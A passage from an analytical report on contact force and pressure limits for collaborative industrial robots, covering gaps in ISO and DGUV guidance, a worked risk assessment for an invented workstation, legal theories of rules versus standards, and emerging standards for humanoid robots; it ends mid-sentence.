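The draft's once-a-day rule is a simple way to include frequency, but it requires the designer to predict how often the machine will touch the same person, which is hard. A robot can record the collisions it detects, but unless it can identify people, the record won't show whether three contacts in a day involved three workers or one. The sharp cut-off is also hard to justify biologically, because a second contact on the same day reduces the permitted trapping force from 43 N to 22 N even if the two contacts are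 on different arms.

Neither document limits how long a robot may keep pressing on a trapped body part, and a worker who is alone may have to wait for help. Surgeons can stop blood flow to an arm with a cuff inflated to about 3 N/cm². A robot that holds a finger well within the pressure limits could also stop blood flow to the finger, and the harm would then depend mainly on how quickly someone can free the worker.

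### Falls and other consequences

A push within the force limits can still cause a serious fall. A 75 kg person weighs about 736 N. If they are standing with their heels 10 cm behind their centre of gravity, a robot pushing steadily on their chest at a height of 1.3 m can tip them backwards with about 57 N (736 × 0.1 / 1.3) unless they step back. That is less than half the 140 N limit for sustained force on the chest. On a clear floor most people would take a step, but on a platform or next to a pallet they may not be able to.

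DGUV wants the force limits to keep robots from knocking people over, but the limits can't do this on their own, because the result depends on what is behind the person. ISO's 2025 draft excludes such consequences of a contact, including falls and heart attacks. The 2018 version also excluded them, but it had an annex on falls onto flat surfaces, with a section on softer floors, which the 2025 draft does not have.

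In 2018, ISO noted that a machine could push someone into another hazard or burn them with a hot surface, and advised designers to consider these effects. For example, a robot carrying a hot part can burn a worker without reaching any force or pressure limit.

### Startle and mental strain

The usual speed calculation assumes that the person stands still, but people reach, turn and flinch. If the Panda arm approaches at 1.39 m/s and a worker's hand moves towards it at 2 m/s, a common assumption for a fast reach, the collision model predicts a force of about 680 N, far above the limit, instead of 280 N. A test with a fixed measuring device would not show this increase. According to Robinson, the review for HSE found that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 gave too little weight to the speed of human movement and to the psychological, behavioural and organisational factors that affect collision risk.

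Working next to a robot can also be stressful even if it never touches anyone. In *Working safely with collaborative robots*, Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature for the workplace safety authorities in New South Wales and interviewed people who make, sell, install, study or use these robots. They list mental strain, lack of trust and complicated interactions with the robot as psychological risks, and found that researchers had studied these risks much less than physical ones.

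The review shows that the problem has been neglected, but it doesn't measure how many workers are affected or how badly. The problem would also be hard to turn into a numeric rule. Slowing a robot usually reduces the force of a collision, but the same arm might unsettle a new employee and bore an experienced one, and a force sensor can't detect either reaction.

HSE, the health and safety regulator, may address some of these gaps in Britain. It announced on 10 June 2026 that it is writing practical guidance with the trade association Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre on how to work safely alongside these robots (*Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry*, 2026).

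### People outside the scope

The robot limits cover only adults at work, although Robinson lists healthcare and domestic service among the fields where robots already work close to people.

The general machinery draft doesn't fill this gap. ISO lists consumers among the people it may affect, and one worked example in the 2018 version was a simple self-driving domestic vehicle. But the 2025 limits also cover only adults. Contact can involve a different body part in children, since a robot arm that would touch an adult's thigh could hit a child in the face.

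The scope includes some people who differ from the volunteers. A pregnant worker is covered as an adult at work, but the limit for her abdomen is the same 110 N as for anyone else's, so any extra protection has to come from the risk assessment.

### Would energy be a better measure?

A robot's controller can estimate the arm's kinetic energy before a collision, but not the force. Kirschner and colleagues argue for energy limits partly for this reason. They consider force and pressure limits impractical because integrators need precise contact models and measurements to apply them.

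They looked for the lowest energies that broke the skin in the sliding tests. With the heavier arm, they saw no cuts or abrasions up to these values:

- 2.68 J for the wedge
- 1.10 J for the thin sheet
- 0.78 J for the pointed corner

A robot with the Panda's effective mass of 5.54 kg carries 0.78 J at about 0.53 m/s. For a perpendicular blow, the limit would be less than half that energy, or a speed below about 0.38 m/s. The force limit for a free hand permits 5.4 J.

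The value for the corner is uncertain because it is barely above the lowest energy the team tested, and even that energy caused some injuries. The true threshold could be lower. The researchers also expect human skin to tolerate no more than pig skin, and they set their thresholds at the 5th percentile of the injury data, which doesn't rule out injury.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* raises the more basic objection that the same energy can drive a needle into the skin or be absorbed harmlessly by a foam ball. It also points out that accurate data on mild injuries are largely unavailable, since most energy thresholds come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are useful for skull fractures but not for bruises. The Twente team therefore accepts pain thresholds as a cautious substitute.

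The pig studies supply some of the missing data, but only for cuts and scrapes to hands and fingers. Kirschner and colleagues agree that injury depends on energy density (energy per unit of area), so their thresholds apply only to contact surfaces like the ones they tested. Much of the difficulty with pressure therefore remains, because an integrator still has to know the shape of the contact.

The 2025 draft has the same problem. For frequent brief contacts, ISO allows 0.18 J/cm², or 0.144 J over the smallest contact area, and states that this energy generates 44 N. If all of it went into compressing a hand with the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assumes, the force would be about 147 N. For the much softer abdomen, it would be about 54 N. A single energy limit therefore isn't equivalent to a single force limit across the whole body.

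Energy limits would still be useful for controlling a robot, especially one that carries edged parts and might hit someone's hand in open space. They would work best alongside the force and pressure limits, with separate values for different shapes.

### What accident figures can show

Accident statistics could in principle show which of these omissions matter most. Kirschner and colleagues support their focus on hands and fingers by citing the German accident insurers' figures for 2023 and a 2024 analysis by Sanders, Şener and Chen of robot-related injuries in severe injury reports to OSHA.

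American employers must report an injury to OSHA if someone is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. These reports are good at revealing serious failures. If many of them involved crushed fingers or falls, regulators would know which hazards to investigate first. But the reports don't include a worker with a bruised forearm, and bruises are the kind of harm the contact limits are supposed to control.

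To judge the limits themselves, researchers would need to know whether the robot was running with power and force limiting, and whether its forces were within the limits when the injury occurred. Injuries in fenced cells, or from robots whose speed someone had raised after the safety test, provide little evidence about whether 140 N is a suitable limit.

They would also need a measure of exposure. The 2024 survey cited in OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia, gives the reported share of workplaces with collaborative robots, but not the hours people spend within reach of one. Without that figure, a rise in injuries could mean that robots have become more dangerous or only that there are more of them.

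### Contacts the limits forbid without much reason

The limits also forbid some contacts that would probably not seriously hurt anyone. A 300 N bump on the back of the hand exceeds the 280 N limit, but the Magdeburg results suggest that it would take about twice that force to bruise a typical person there.

The 2025 draft would forbid far more, because its limit is 22 N, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. European lift standards allow a closing door to push with up to 150 N, and people of all ages use lifts every day. A low limit makes sense for a small, hard object that presses on someone hundreds of times a day, but applying it to every contact area would rule out many broad, gentle pushes.

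The ban on sharp contact is too broad in a different way, because it applies regardless of speed or whether the hand can move away. Robots in electronics factories often handle printed circuit boards, which are light but have hard edges. In the 2024 pig tests, Kirschner and colleagues saw no cuts from the thin metal sheet at up to 0.5 m/s when the limb was free to recoil. A robot moving a board through open space at half that speed would be unlikely to do much damage, although a trapped finger would still be at risk.

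Kirschner and colleagues (2026) count even a paper cut as unacceptable, in line with current safety standards, but suggest that this could change if roboticists came to tolerate superficial cuts that are unlikely to happen. People who handle circuit boards by hand already risk such cuts, and some of them will keep getting cut if a rule against any cut prevents a slow robot from doing the job.

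## Risk assessment around the limits in a working installation

An integrator can apply the contact limits only to contacts that someone has already identified. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), which specifies how to measure contact forces, gives no method for identifying contact hazards. The risk assessment must identify them, and it must also cover cuts, falls and the other harms that the limits leave out.

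### The steps of ISO 12100

Faria, Colim and colleagues, in *Safety Requirements for the Design of Collaborative Robotic Workstations in Europe*, divide the assessment in ISO 12100 into four steps. Risk reduction follows as a fifth:

1. Set the limits of the machine. These are the boundaries of its use: what it does, who works with it, how much space it takes up and how long it should last.
2. Identify the hazards in normal operation, setting up and maintenance.
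3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.
4. Evaluate each risk, which means deciding whether it is acceptable.
5. Reduce the unacceptable risks, first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards such as light curtains, and last by giving people information such as warnings and training. Then repeat the assessment, because a new measure can create a new hazard.

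The contact limits help with the third and fourth steps. If a blunt contact stays within them, the integrator can treat its severity as acceptable without guessing how much it would hurt. They don't help identify the contact, and they don't account for its probability.

Many firms express the third step as a score. In SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), an Australian template, the assessor rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 3 and multiplies the ratings. A score of 3 to 8 requires medium action, 9 to 18 high action and 27 immediate action.

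Such scores can conflict with the contact limits. Suppose a robot often nudges a worker's arm without warning but stays well within the limits. The severity is 1 and the other two ratings are 3, so the score is 9 and the template calls for high action. An amputation that is very unlikely and easy to foresee scores only 3. SafeWork NSW partly corrects for this by asking for specific attention to any rating of 3, but the ratings are still judgements.

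### An illustrative installation

This installation and its measurements are invented. An arm takes machined aluminium blocks from a tray and places them in a fixture on a table 90 cm high. A worker on the other side of the table drives two screws into each block and removes it. One cycle takes 20 seconds. The arm, with its gripper and a block, has an effective mass of 8 kg according to ISO's simplified formula.

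The integrator starts with what people will do at the table, including when something goes wrong. DGUV lists situations to expect, such as reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, dealing with a malfunction and picking up a fallen part. For this table, they lead to four contacts:

| Situation | Body part | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The worker leans in to check a block | Face | Prevent contact |
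| The worker bends down for a dropped screw | Head | Prevent contact |
| The arm swings past while the worker reaches for the tray | Forearm, free to move | Keep within 320 N and 360 N/cm² |
| The gripper comes down while a hand is in the fixture | Hand, trapped | Keep within 140 N and 190 N/cm² |

DGUV requires the arm to be kept away from people's heads, so the integrator puts a clear screen above the fixture, with a gap underneath for the worker's hands, and keeps the arm's path low. The arm also has to stay behind the edge of the table so that it can't hit someone who bends down in front of it.

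The robot's controller can enforce these boundaries with virtual planes that the arm may not cross. But Gualtieri, Rauch and Vidoni (2022), in *Development and validation of guidelines for safety in human-robot collaborative assembly systems*, warn that such planes usually restrict only the tool's reference point. The gripper could stay low over the table while the arm's elbow swings out at head height. The integrator therefore also limits the individual joints and adds mechanical stops that also work when someone moves the arm by hand.

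The robot arm crosses the table at 0.8 m/s. If it hits a worker's forearm that is free to move, the ISO collision formula predicts a force of about 200 N, within the 320 N limit. The gripper's rounded housing also keeps the pressure low. This result holds only if there is nothing behind the worker's arm that could trap it.

The main trapping point is between the block and the fixture. DGUV accepts that an integrator can't always prevent trapping, but says any remaining trapping should affect only the upper limbs. A hand caught in the fixture meets that condition, but a hip caught between the robot arm and a wall would not.

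The gripper comes down at 0.25 m/s, and the first test gives 190 N and 340 N/cm². Both readings are too high, and under DGUV's rule one would have been enough to fail the installation. The integrator considers four changes:

- *Slower motion.* If force and pressure fall in proportion to speed, 0.18 m/s would bring the force down to 137 N, but the pressure would still be 245 N/cm². At 0.12 m/s, the readings would be about 91 N and 163 N/cm². Slowing down for only the last 10 cm adds less than half a second to the cycle.
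- *A padded gripper.* Padding spreads the load, but the block sticks out below the gripper and would hit the hand first. Padding would help only as a soft sleeve that reaches past the block.
- *A changed path.* The arm could approach from the far side, 20 mm above the fixture, and lower the block only at the end. It would then push most of a hand out of the way towards the worker. Fingers are thinner than 20 mm, though, so it could still trap them.
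- *A light curtain.* This would stop the arm whenever a hand reached in. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 60 cm in that time. The curtain would have to stand roughly that far from the fixture, which is too far for someone who has to drive screws into the block.

The integrator changes the path first, because ISO 12100 puts design before safeguards, and then slows the robot to 0.12 m/s for the last 10 cm. The lower speed counts in the test only if a safety function monitors it. A second test gives 95 N and 165 N/cm², so the hand contact passes.

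A trapped worker also needs a way to get free. DGUV suggests a switch that releases the arm's brakes, but the integrator would have to check that the arm doesn't then sink onto the worker's hand. The integrator also writes instructions for the user, who should provide good lighting and a non-slip floor and keep other people away from the table.

In this example, the integrator could use the limits to decide whether the forearm and hand contacts were acceptable, but not to predict that the worker would bend down for a screw or that the block would reach the hand before the padding did.

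### When a passed test isn't enough

A robot can be too dangerous to work beside even if it passes every force test. Control Design reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots told an audience in 2016 that a robot too weak to hurt anyone would still be unacceptable if it were handling a knife. She said the installation should have proper guards. Universal Robots sells force-limited arms, so her answer went against its commercial interest.

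A knife can cut skin with a force far below 140 N. The limits apply only to blunt contact, so an assessor who rejects the installation because of the knife isn't overruling them. But the assessor has to notice the knife in the second step, when identifying the hazards.

SafeWork NSW is less strict on this point. For a robot whose tool uses dangerous equipment, it gives the example of reducing the speed and including power and force limits as an administrative control. That could make sense for a heavy tool with blunt surfaces, but it would not be enough for a knife. The category is also odd, because a monitored force limit doesn't depend on people following procedures, as administrative controls normally do.

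The aluminium blocks could raise the same problem. If a supplier stopped removing the burrs left by machining, a block could cut a finger at a force that passes the test. The integrator would have to require smooth edges or keep hands away from the moving block, perhaps by moving the screwdriving to a second table behind a light curtain.

### Can judgement excuse a failed test?

After a failed test, the integrator normally lowers the robot's force setting and speed, then changes the design if the pressure is still too high.

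That advice dates from 2017. The limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 are guidance, and ISO explained in the 2020 draft of that edition that guidance leaves room for alternatives. An integrator can therefore propose another limit but has to justify it.

Replacing ISO's default reliability levels after a fuller risk assessment doesn't help with a failed contact test. According to Nelson Shea's *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (2022), written while both parts were still drafts, only integrators can replace these levels, because a robot manufacturer has to meet the ones listed in Part 1.

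Otto Görnemann of the sensor manufacturer SICK, writing for KAN, explains that integrators may choose their own assessment method but must use the risk parameters and thresholds that ISO prescribes. The aim is for similar installations to get similar results. The procedure determines how reliably a controller must hold a speed or force, but it does not set how hard the robot may press on a hand.

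An integrator with a failed test could make three kinds of argument:

- *The contact is very unlikely.* This is weak, because the limits are the same for rare and frequent contacts. Even for head contacts that an integrator has reduced to a minimum, DGUV still requires measurements. The integrator would have to show that the contact isn't reasonably foreseeable, or change the layout so that it can't happen.
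- *The reading doesn't represent the real contact.* This can be valid. A fixed measuring device, for example, overstates the force on a hand that is free to move. But the argument corrects the test and leaves the limit as it is.
- *The limit is too strict for this contact.* This is the only argument for exceeding a limit, and it needs evidence about injuries to that part of the body from that kind of surface.

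None of these would have made the first test result in the example acceptable, because workers put their hands in the fixture every 20 seconds, the trapped hand couldn't recoil, and the integrator had no injury data to support 190 N.

Official guidance on using the 2025 edition is late. Matthias Umbreit, writing for IBF Solutions, expected a technical report with practical explanations by the end of 2025. ISO still lists the report as under development, and its committee draft moved to the next stage in March 2026.

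### How integrators work in practice

Real assessments are often less thorough than the one above. For *Collaborative Robotics* (2019), Jocelyn, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues visited four companies in Quebec and interviewed integrators, workers and the firms that had bought the robots. The integrators called risk assessment the most difficult step. They often identified the risks without estimating them, so they had no sound basis for deciding how reliable the safety functions needed to be.

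Workers took little part in planning the installations, although they know best how often a screw falls or a part jams. In New South Wales, the law requires firms to consult them, and SafeWork NSW's template has a list for recording who was consulted.

The Quebec study is small and describes an early stage of the technology. Only one of the four companies had a running installation. But other sources describe a similar problem. According to *Stakeholders’ perspectives on safety-related human–robot collaborative scenarios*, a questionnaire and interview study, people often believe these robots are inherently safe and so greatly underestimate the need for safety measures. In Automation World's *Do Collaborative Robots Need Safety Risk Assessments?*, Devin Murray says firms often overlook risk assessments, and even more often with these robots, for the same reason. Murray speaks for a safety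 supplier, which benefits when firms order more assessments.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that the many users who buy equipment and integrate it themselves may think Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't apply to them. It does, because its requirements cover integration, whoever does it.

The robot manufacturer's certificate can't prove that the whole installation is safe, because the manufacturer doesn't know about the fixture, the aluminium blocks or the worker's hands. A buyer may still mistake it for such proof.

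The certificate may not even cover a complete safety function. Jocelyn and colleagues point out that the reliability rating of a robot's safety controller applies only to signal processing. If an integrator connects a cheap presence sensor to a highly rated controller and the sensor fails, the controller cannot respond when someone walks up to the robot. The function as a whole is therefore less reliable than the rating on the certificate.

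According to Nelson Shea, many safety functions, including force and speed monitoring, need either a redundant system or a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is equivalent to about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. A sensor made for counting boxes is unlikely to come with evidence that it is this reliable.

A Universal Robots user forum thread, *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, contains two opposite mistakes. Someone asks whether the 2025 edition forbids speeds above 0.25 m/s in collaborative applications. One reply says that people may do whatever they want if they do their own risk assessment. Another describes a safety engineer who held a force gauge against the robot in the positions that looked more dangerous and approved the installation if the reading was within the limits.

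The first reply is right that 0.25 m/s isn't a general speed limit for these applications, but doing a risk assessment doesn't by itself make an unsafe speed acceptable. The second reply describes a useful test, but a force gauge alone can't measure pressure. The same person also suggests that signs, training and protective equipment can justify a higher speed. A sign doesn't reduce the force of a collision, and the limits still apply if contact remains foreseeable. These comments are anonymous, so they illustrate the mistakes but don't show how common they are.

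The closest thing to a direct comparison of assessors comes from IRSST, Quebec's research institute for workplace safety. In *Laboratory Identification of Elements Essential to the Process of Safely Integrating Cobotic Cells*, two integrators each built an installation for the same two industrial tasks while researchers followed their decisions from beginning to end. The full report by Jocelyn, Ledoux and colleagues, *Identification en laboratoire des éléments essentiels au processus d'intégration sécuritaire de cellules cobotiques*, describes the tasks as work at a simulated press and on an engine.

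At the press, one integrator had to rework the virtual safety planes, while the other had trouble with the risk analysis and a laser scanner. The researchers also recorded that one integrator stood in a trapping zone between a wall and the back of the press, even though integrators are responsible for finding such zones.

IRSST found that the integrators' training in machinery safety and the feedback they received from people around them were essential. The feedback led them to question their first choices and correct them where necessary. The choice of robot, the part and tool, and the required cycle time also affected the results. The study covered only two integrators, so it can't show how much assessors differ in general, but it supports having a second person review an assessment.

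Guidelines can also help people with less experience. Gualtieri and colleagues gave theirs to manufacturing engineers who weren't safety experts and had them improve an assembly station step by step. The guidelines give the highest priority to removing trapping points through layout and rounded edges, followed by sensors and speed limits. The researchers concluded that the guidelines worked, but they judged the improvements in a virtual model of a laboratory station, so their result is weak evidence about accidents in factories.

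Poor assessments have not produced an obvious rise in injuries, at least in Germany. Between 2011 and 2018, industrial robots there were involved in 72 to 170 accidents a year that kept someone off work for at least three days, according to figures from Umbreit that Nelson Shea presented. The number of robots grew strongly over that period without a matching rise in injuries. These figures cover industrial robots in general, many of them behind fences, so a problem specific to shared workspaces could easily go unnoticed.

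### Software that searches for missed hazards

Software can search for contacts that an assessor has overlooked. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated person into a model of a robot installation and used an algorithm to search for ways that person could get hurt.

The simulated person can combine six walking movements with six upper-body movements, such as bending forward, which gives 36 possible actions. Each action lasts 0.2 seconds, and a sequence consists of eight. That gives about 2.8 trillion sequences (36⁸), far too many to try all of them, so the algorithm devotes more of its attempts to sequences that have come close to causing harm. At each moment, the program also checks whether the person's arm could reach the robot, including around or behind a barrier.

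The program that searches for hazards uses the contact limits to define harm. It records a hazard when the person touches the robot while the robot is moving fast enough, by ISO's collision formula, to exceed the force limit for that part of the body. The limits give the search a clear target, where it would otherwise depend on imagination.

The researchers planted a safety flaw in each of six simulated workplaces and ran the program ten times on each. It missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, compared with seven for a random search. The result is promising, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

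A sequence also lasts only 1.6 seconds, which is long enough to reach through an opening but too short to drop a screw, look for it and crawl under the table. The program has the same weaknesses as the collision formula it uses, which underestimated the force on a trapped hand in tests by Kirschner and colleagues. The program does not account for component failures, and it can report contacts that would be harmless, for example when the robot is moving away from the person. Huck and colleagues therefore have a human replay each case and decide whether the hazard is realistic.

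### Checking again after changes

An assessment describes an installation as it was on a particular day. DGUV says that firms should inspect these installations every year, with at least a visual check and a test of the safety functions. It also lists changes that can alter the contact forces:

- rebuilding the installation or using it for something else
- a new program or different parts
- wear in the joints and brakes
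- accidents, collisions and repairs

After wear or a repair, the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements may be enough, depending on the type of robot. SafeWork NSW also asks for a new risk assessment after a near miss or when the surrounding workspace changes.

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, ISO defines a robot application as a machine that includes the workpieces and the task program. Under that definition, loading a new program or switching to a different workpiece changes the machine. These changes are easy to underestimate because the robot stays the same.

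Suppose the firm in the example switches to a block that weighs 2 kg more. The effective mass rises from 8 to 10 kg, and the collision formula gives about 12% more force at the same speed. The force measured for a trapped hand would rise from 95 to about 106 N, still within the limit. If the new block also has narrower edges that touch the hand over half the area, the pressure would more than double, from 165 to about 370 N/cm², and the installation would exceed the pressure limit.

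Repeating the old measurements won't catch every change. Suppose someone parks a heavy trolley beside the table, where the worker's forearm used to have room to swing clear of the robot. The trolley can now trap the forearm, so the force limit drops from 320 to 160 N. The predicted force rises from about 200 to 450 N, because the forearm can no longer move away. The robot, program and gripper haven't changed since the last inspection, so the inspector has to notice the trolley.

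## Numeric rules and open judgement compared

Between 2006 and 2016, ISO tried three ways of limiting robot contact: first one set of figures for the whole robot, then no fixed values, and finally a list for each part of the body. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares three very similar ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday.
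- Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a category listed in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other values.

Diver, a law professor, looks for three qualities in a rule. It is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning for the people who use it, accessible if they can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent, but it grounds many pilots who could still fly safely. The "unreasonable risk" rule matches the aim, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones accurately, but they are hard to apply.

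ISO's 150 N limit had the same strengths and weaknesses as the age limit. The 2011 edition resembled the "unreasonable risk" version, and the present list of limits resembles the tables. The list matches what the body can tolerate more closely than the 150 N limit did, but it takes much more work to apply.

Diver warns against judging a rule's transparency from its wording alone, and suggests measuring how often people agree when given the same hypothetical cases. Kirschner and colleagues came close to such a test when they worked out five interpretations of one contact, which led to very different speeds for the same robot arm. By that measure, the contact limits are much less transparent than they look.

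### The cost of settling the number first

Kaplow compares rules and open-ended standards by their costs. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to research its content before anyone acts. An open-ended standard costs more to use, because everyone bound by it has to work out what it requires, and a court may have to do so again later. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if

n × (cₛ − cᵣ) > R

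where n is the number of times people apply the norm, cₛ and cᵣ are the costs of applying the standard and the rule once, and R is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose research into tolerable forces costs €2 million and saves each integrator €4,000 in expert advice. The research pays for itself after 500 installations. These figures are invented, but no integrator could repeat the Mainz pain tests for one gripper.

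Testing makes little difference to the comparison. It takes far longer than reading a speedometer, but an integrator without a numeric limit would still need to know how hard the robot presses.

Kaplow's argument for rules is strongest when a norm applies often to similar cases. Grippers can trap hands in a great many installations, so a limit for the hand justifies the research needed to set it. Burrs, pallets and platforms vary from one plant to the next, which is a good reason to leave cuts and falls to the risk assessment. Repeated contact, such as a robot brushing the same forearm hundreds of times a shift, raises much the same question everywhere, yet each integrator has to answer it without data. On Kaplow's reasoning, repeated contact would be a good subject for the next round of research funding.

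Kaplow also separates when a norm's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules seem to fit individual cases badly partly because people compare simple rules with judgement that considers everything. ISO improved the fit by moving from one number to many, while keeping a numeric rule. But more detail can't supply facts that nobody has in advance, such as whether someone will leave a trolley beside the robot.

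### Who decides how much force is acceptable

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning that people who follow it apply it even where it fails its purpose. An official who looked only at the purpose of a minimum driving age would assess each driver and treat the age as a rule of thumb.

The usual reason for accepting such failures is predictability. A gripper manufacturer can design for a pressure of 190 N/cm² before it has a customer. But Schauer thinks people often overstate this argument, and the five readings of one robot contact suggest he is right here.

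He puts more weight on how rules allocate power. Under a limit of 55 miles per hour, a police officer may measure a car's speed but may not choose which speeds are unlawful. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" also makes that choice.

A better argument for contact limits is that the integrator benefits from a faster robot, while the worker gets the bruise. An integrator who could freely choose the acceptable force would have a reason to set it high. Robot manufacturers help write ISO standards, so the committee isn't neutral either, but it has to choose a number before anyone knows which installation will be behind schedule.

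Diver adds that precise rules help most when violations are easy to hide. If someone raises a robot's speed after the safety test, a visitor may not notice, but an inspector with a measuring device can catch it.

ISO returned some of this power to integrators by making the annex with the limits informative rather than mandatory. Schauer describes legal systems in which rules have presumptive force, so officials follow them unless there are strong enough reasons not to. The contact limits work roughly this way. He also describes people who judge each case on its merits but include the value of having a rule in that judgement. An integrator who wants a higher limit should consider that value too, because every exception makes installations harder to compare and inspect.

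Exceptions can make a rule looser or stricter. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule seems to take less authority than extending the ban to bears and pigs. With robots, the stricter exception is easier to justify, because the integrator is the person the rule is supposed to restrain. An integrator can reject a permitted contact as part of a risk assessment because the edge looks sharp, but needs injury data to allow a contact above the limit.

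### Clear words and unclear purposes

New inventions keep producing borderline cases of a rule, and logic can't settle them. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, accepts that a sound decision in such cases depends on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replies that people look for the objectives of a whole provision, not the standard meanings of single words.

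Hart and Fuller would both consult the rule's purpose to decide whether a hand is trapped. They would differ over a clear case, such as a 300 N bump on the back of a free hand, which would probably injure nobody. Hart would say the contact plainly exceeds the limit, even if the limit is a poor one, whereas Fuller would first ask what the limit is for.

An informative annex leaves room for both numeric rules and judgement. When a contact exceeds the limit, the integrator can use the limit's purpose to argue for a higher one. But that purpose isn't clear, because the limits come partly from pain tests and partly from injury research. An integrator who wants to prevent pain would have to lower most of them, while one who only wants to prevent injury could raise some. Fuller's method works only when a rule's purpose is clearer than its words, and ISO hasn't supplied such a purpose.

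### A result to achieve and a process to follow

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify regulations by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan, which usually means identifying hazards, choosing measures against them and checking that the measures work.

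Contact limits are performance-based, so an integrator can get below 140 N by slowing the robot, padding it or changing its path. The goal is an uninjured worker, and force is a substitute that an integrator can measure before anyone gets hurt. Coglianese and Lazer accept substitutes that correlate well with the real result, but for impacts on most of the body, nobody has shown how well force and pressure predict a bruise.

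Risk assessment under ISO 12100 is management-based. It prescribes the steps but leaves the firm to find the hazards and choose the measures.

Performance-based regulation works when results are easy enough to measure, and technology-based regulation works when firms are alike and their technology is stable. Where neither set of conditions holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation. Robot installations differ too much for ISO to prescribe one gripper or layout, but blunt force is measurable, so a limit on it makes sense. A fall from a platform or a worker's anxiety is much harder to measure in advance, so requiring firms to plan for such hazards is better than setting a limit.

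Food safety rules in the United States combine numbers and planning in a similar way. Meat and poultry processors must identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any failures. They choose their own limits, whereas ISO gives integrators a list of limits. Inspectors can also find a processor in violation for shipping contaminated food, even if the processor has a plan.

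A duty to plan can produce paperwork without leading to action. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them, but not to carry out the plan. Similarly, the integrators in Quebec who identified risks without estimating them produced documents that didn't help them decide what to do. A force limit is useful because an inspector can check it without repeating the whole assessment.

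### Four ways to combine a number with judgement

A contact limit can play four different roles in a wider duty to make a machine safe:

| Role of the limit | If the reading is above it | If the reading is below it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The contact is forbidden | The firm must still deal with all other risks |
| Safe harbour | The firm must prove safety in another way | The firm has done its duty |
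| Default | The firm needs evidence for a higher limit | The force is acceptable unless there is evidence against it |
| Evidence of severity | The harm may be serious | The harm is probably slight |

ISO 10218-2 fits the third description best, because integrators can replace the annex's values if they have good reasons. DGUV's guidance sheet is stricter and does not allow the limits to be exceeded, while in American law the limits are at most evidence.

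Treating the numeric limits as a safe harbour has the least support. In the EU, the presumption of conformity depends on the normative clauses, not on the force and pressure readings. A safe harbour would also give integrators a reason to stop looking for hazards once the robot had passed.

A ceiling would be easier to enforce than a default, but the evidence isn't good enough to set one yet, because the present limits may be too high for the neck and lower than necessary for the hand.

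These roles matter most when a robot passes the test and then injures someone. Suppose one of these accidents happens in the invented installation described earlier, a month after the gripper passed its test:

- **The gripper bruises a worker's hand with the force measured in the test.** A safe harbour would protect the integrator completely. With a default, the worker would have to show why the limit was unsuitable, for example because the gripper had caught the same hand many times. A ceiling would give the integrator no defence, because staying below it is only one of several duties.
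- **A burr on an aluminium block cuts a finger.** The test result is irrelevant, since the limits apply only to blunt contact. The dispute would be about whether the integrator should have expected burrs. Even a safe harbour should cover only the kind of harm that the test measures.
- **The arm crushes a forearm against a trolley that someone parked there after the test.** The integrator measured a different contact. Much would depend on whether the instructions told the employer to keep the area clear, and whether the integrator should have expected people to ignore them.

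When a numeric limit is a default, an integrator can cite a passed test as a good answer to the claim that the permitted force was too high, but not to the claim that they overlooked something.

### Robots that can fall

Humanoid robots are the kind of invention Hart had in mind. In a reader's comment on The Robot Report's article about the 2025 edition, Akshay Chalana points out that ISO now defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that may be fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform. Chalana concludes that a humanoid can qualify, although ISO 10218 won't cover the hazards of its movement. This reading is plausible, but it depends on counting the robot's legs as a mobile platform.

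Most robot standards assume that the machine is fixed or stays upright without active balancing, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). The MTA, a British trade association, reported in its 2025 notice *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal* that no ISO safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots existed or was in development.

ISO is now writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Work on the European version, DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*,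 began in January 2026.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO has left the integration of these robots to a later Part 2. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction only a person controls. The same humanoid could therefore be covered when it walks by itself but not while someone steers it remotely.

If a humanoid's arm hits a worker, the existing limits are still useful, because a chest tolerates no more force from a humanoid than from any other robot. A fall is another matter. Take an invented humanoid that weighs 60 kg and stands 1.7 m tall, and suppose it tips over like a stiff, uniform rod with its feet in place:

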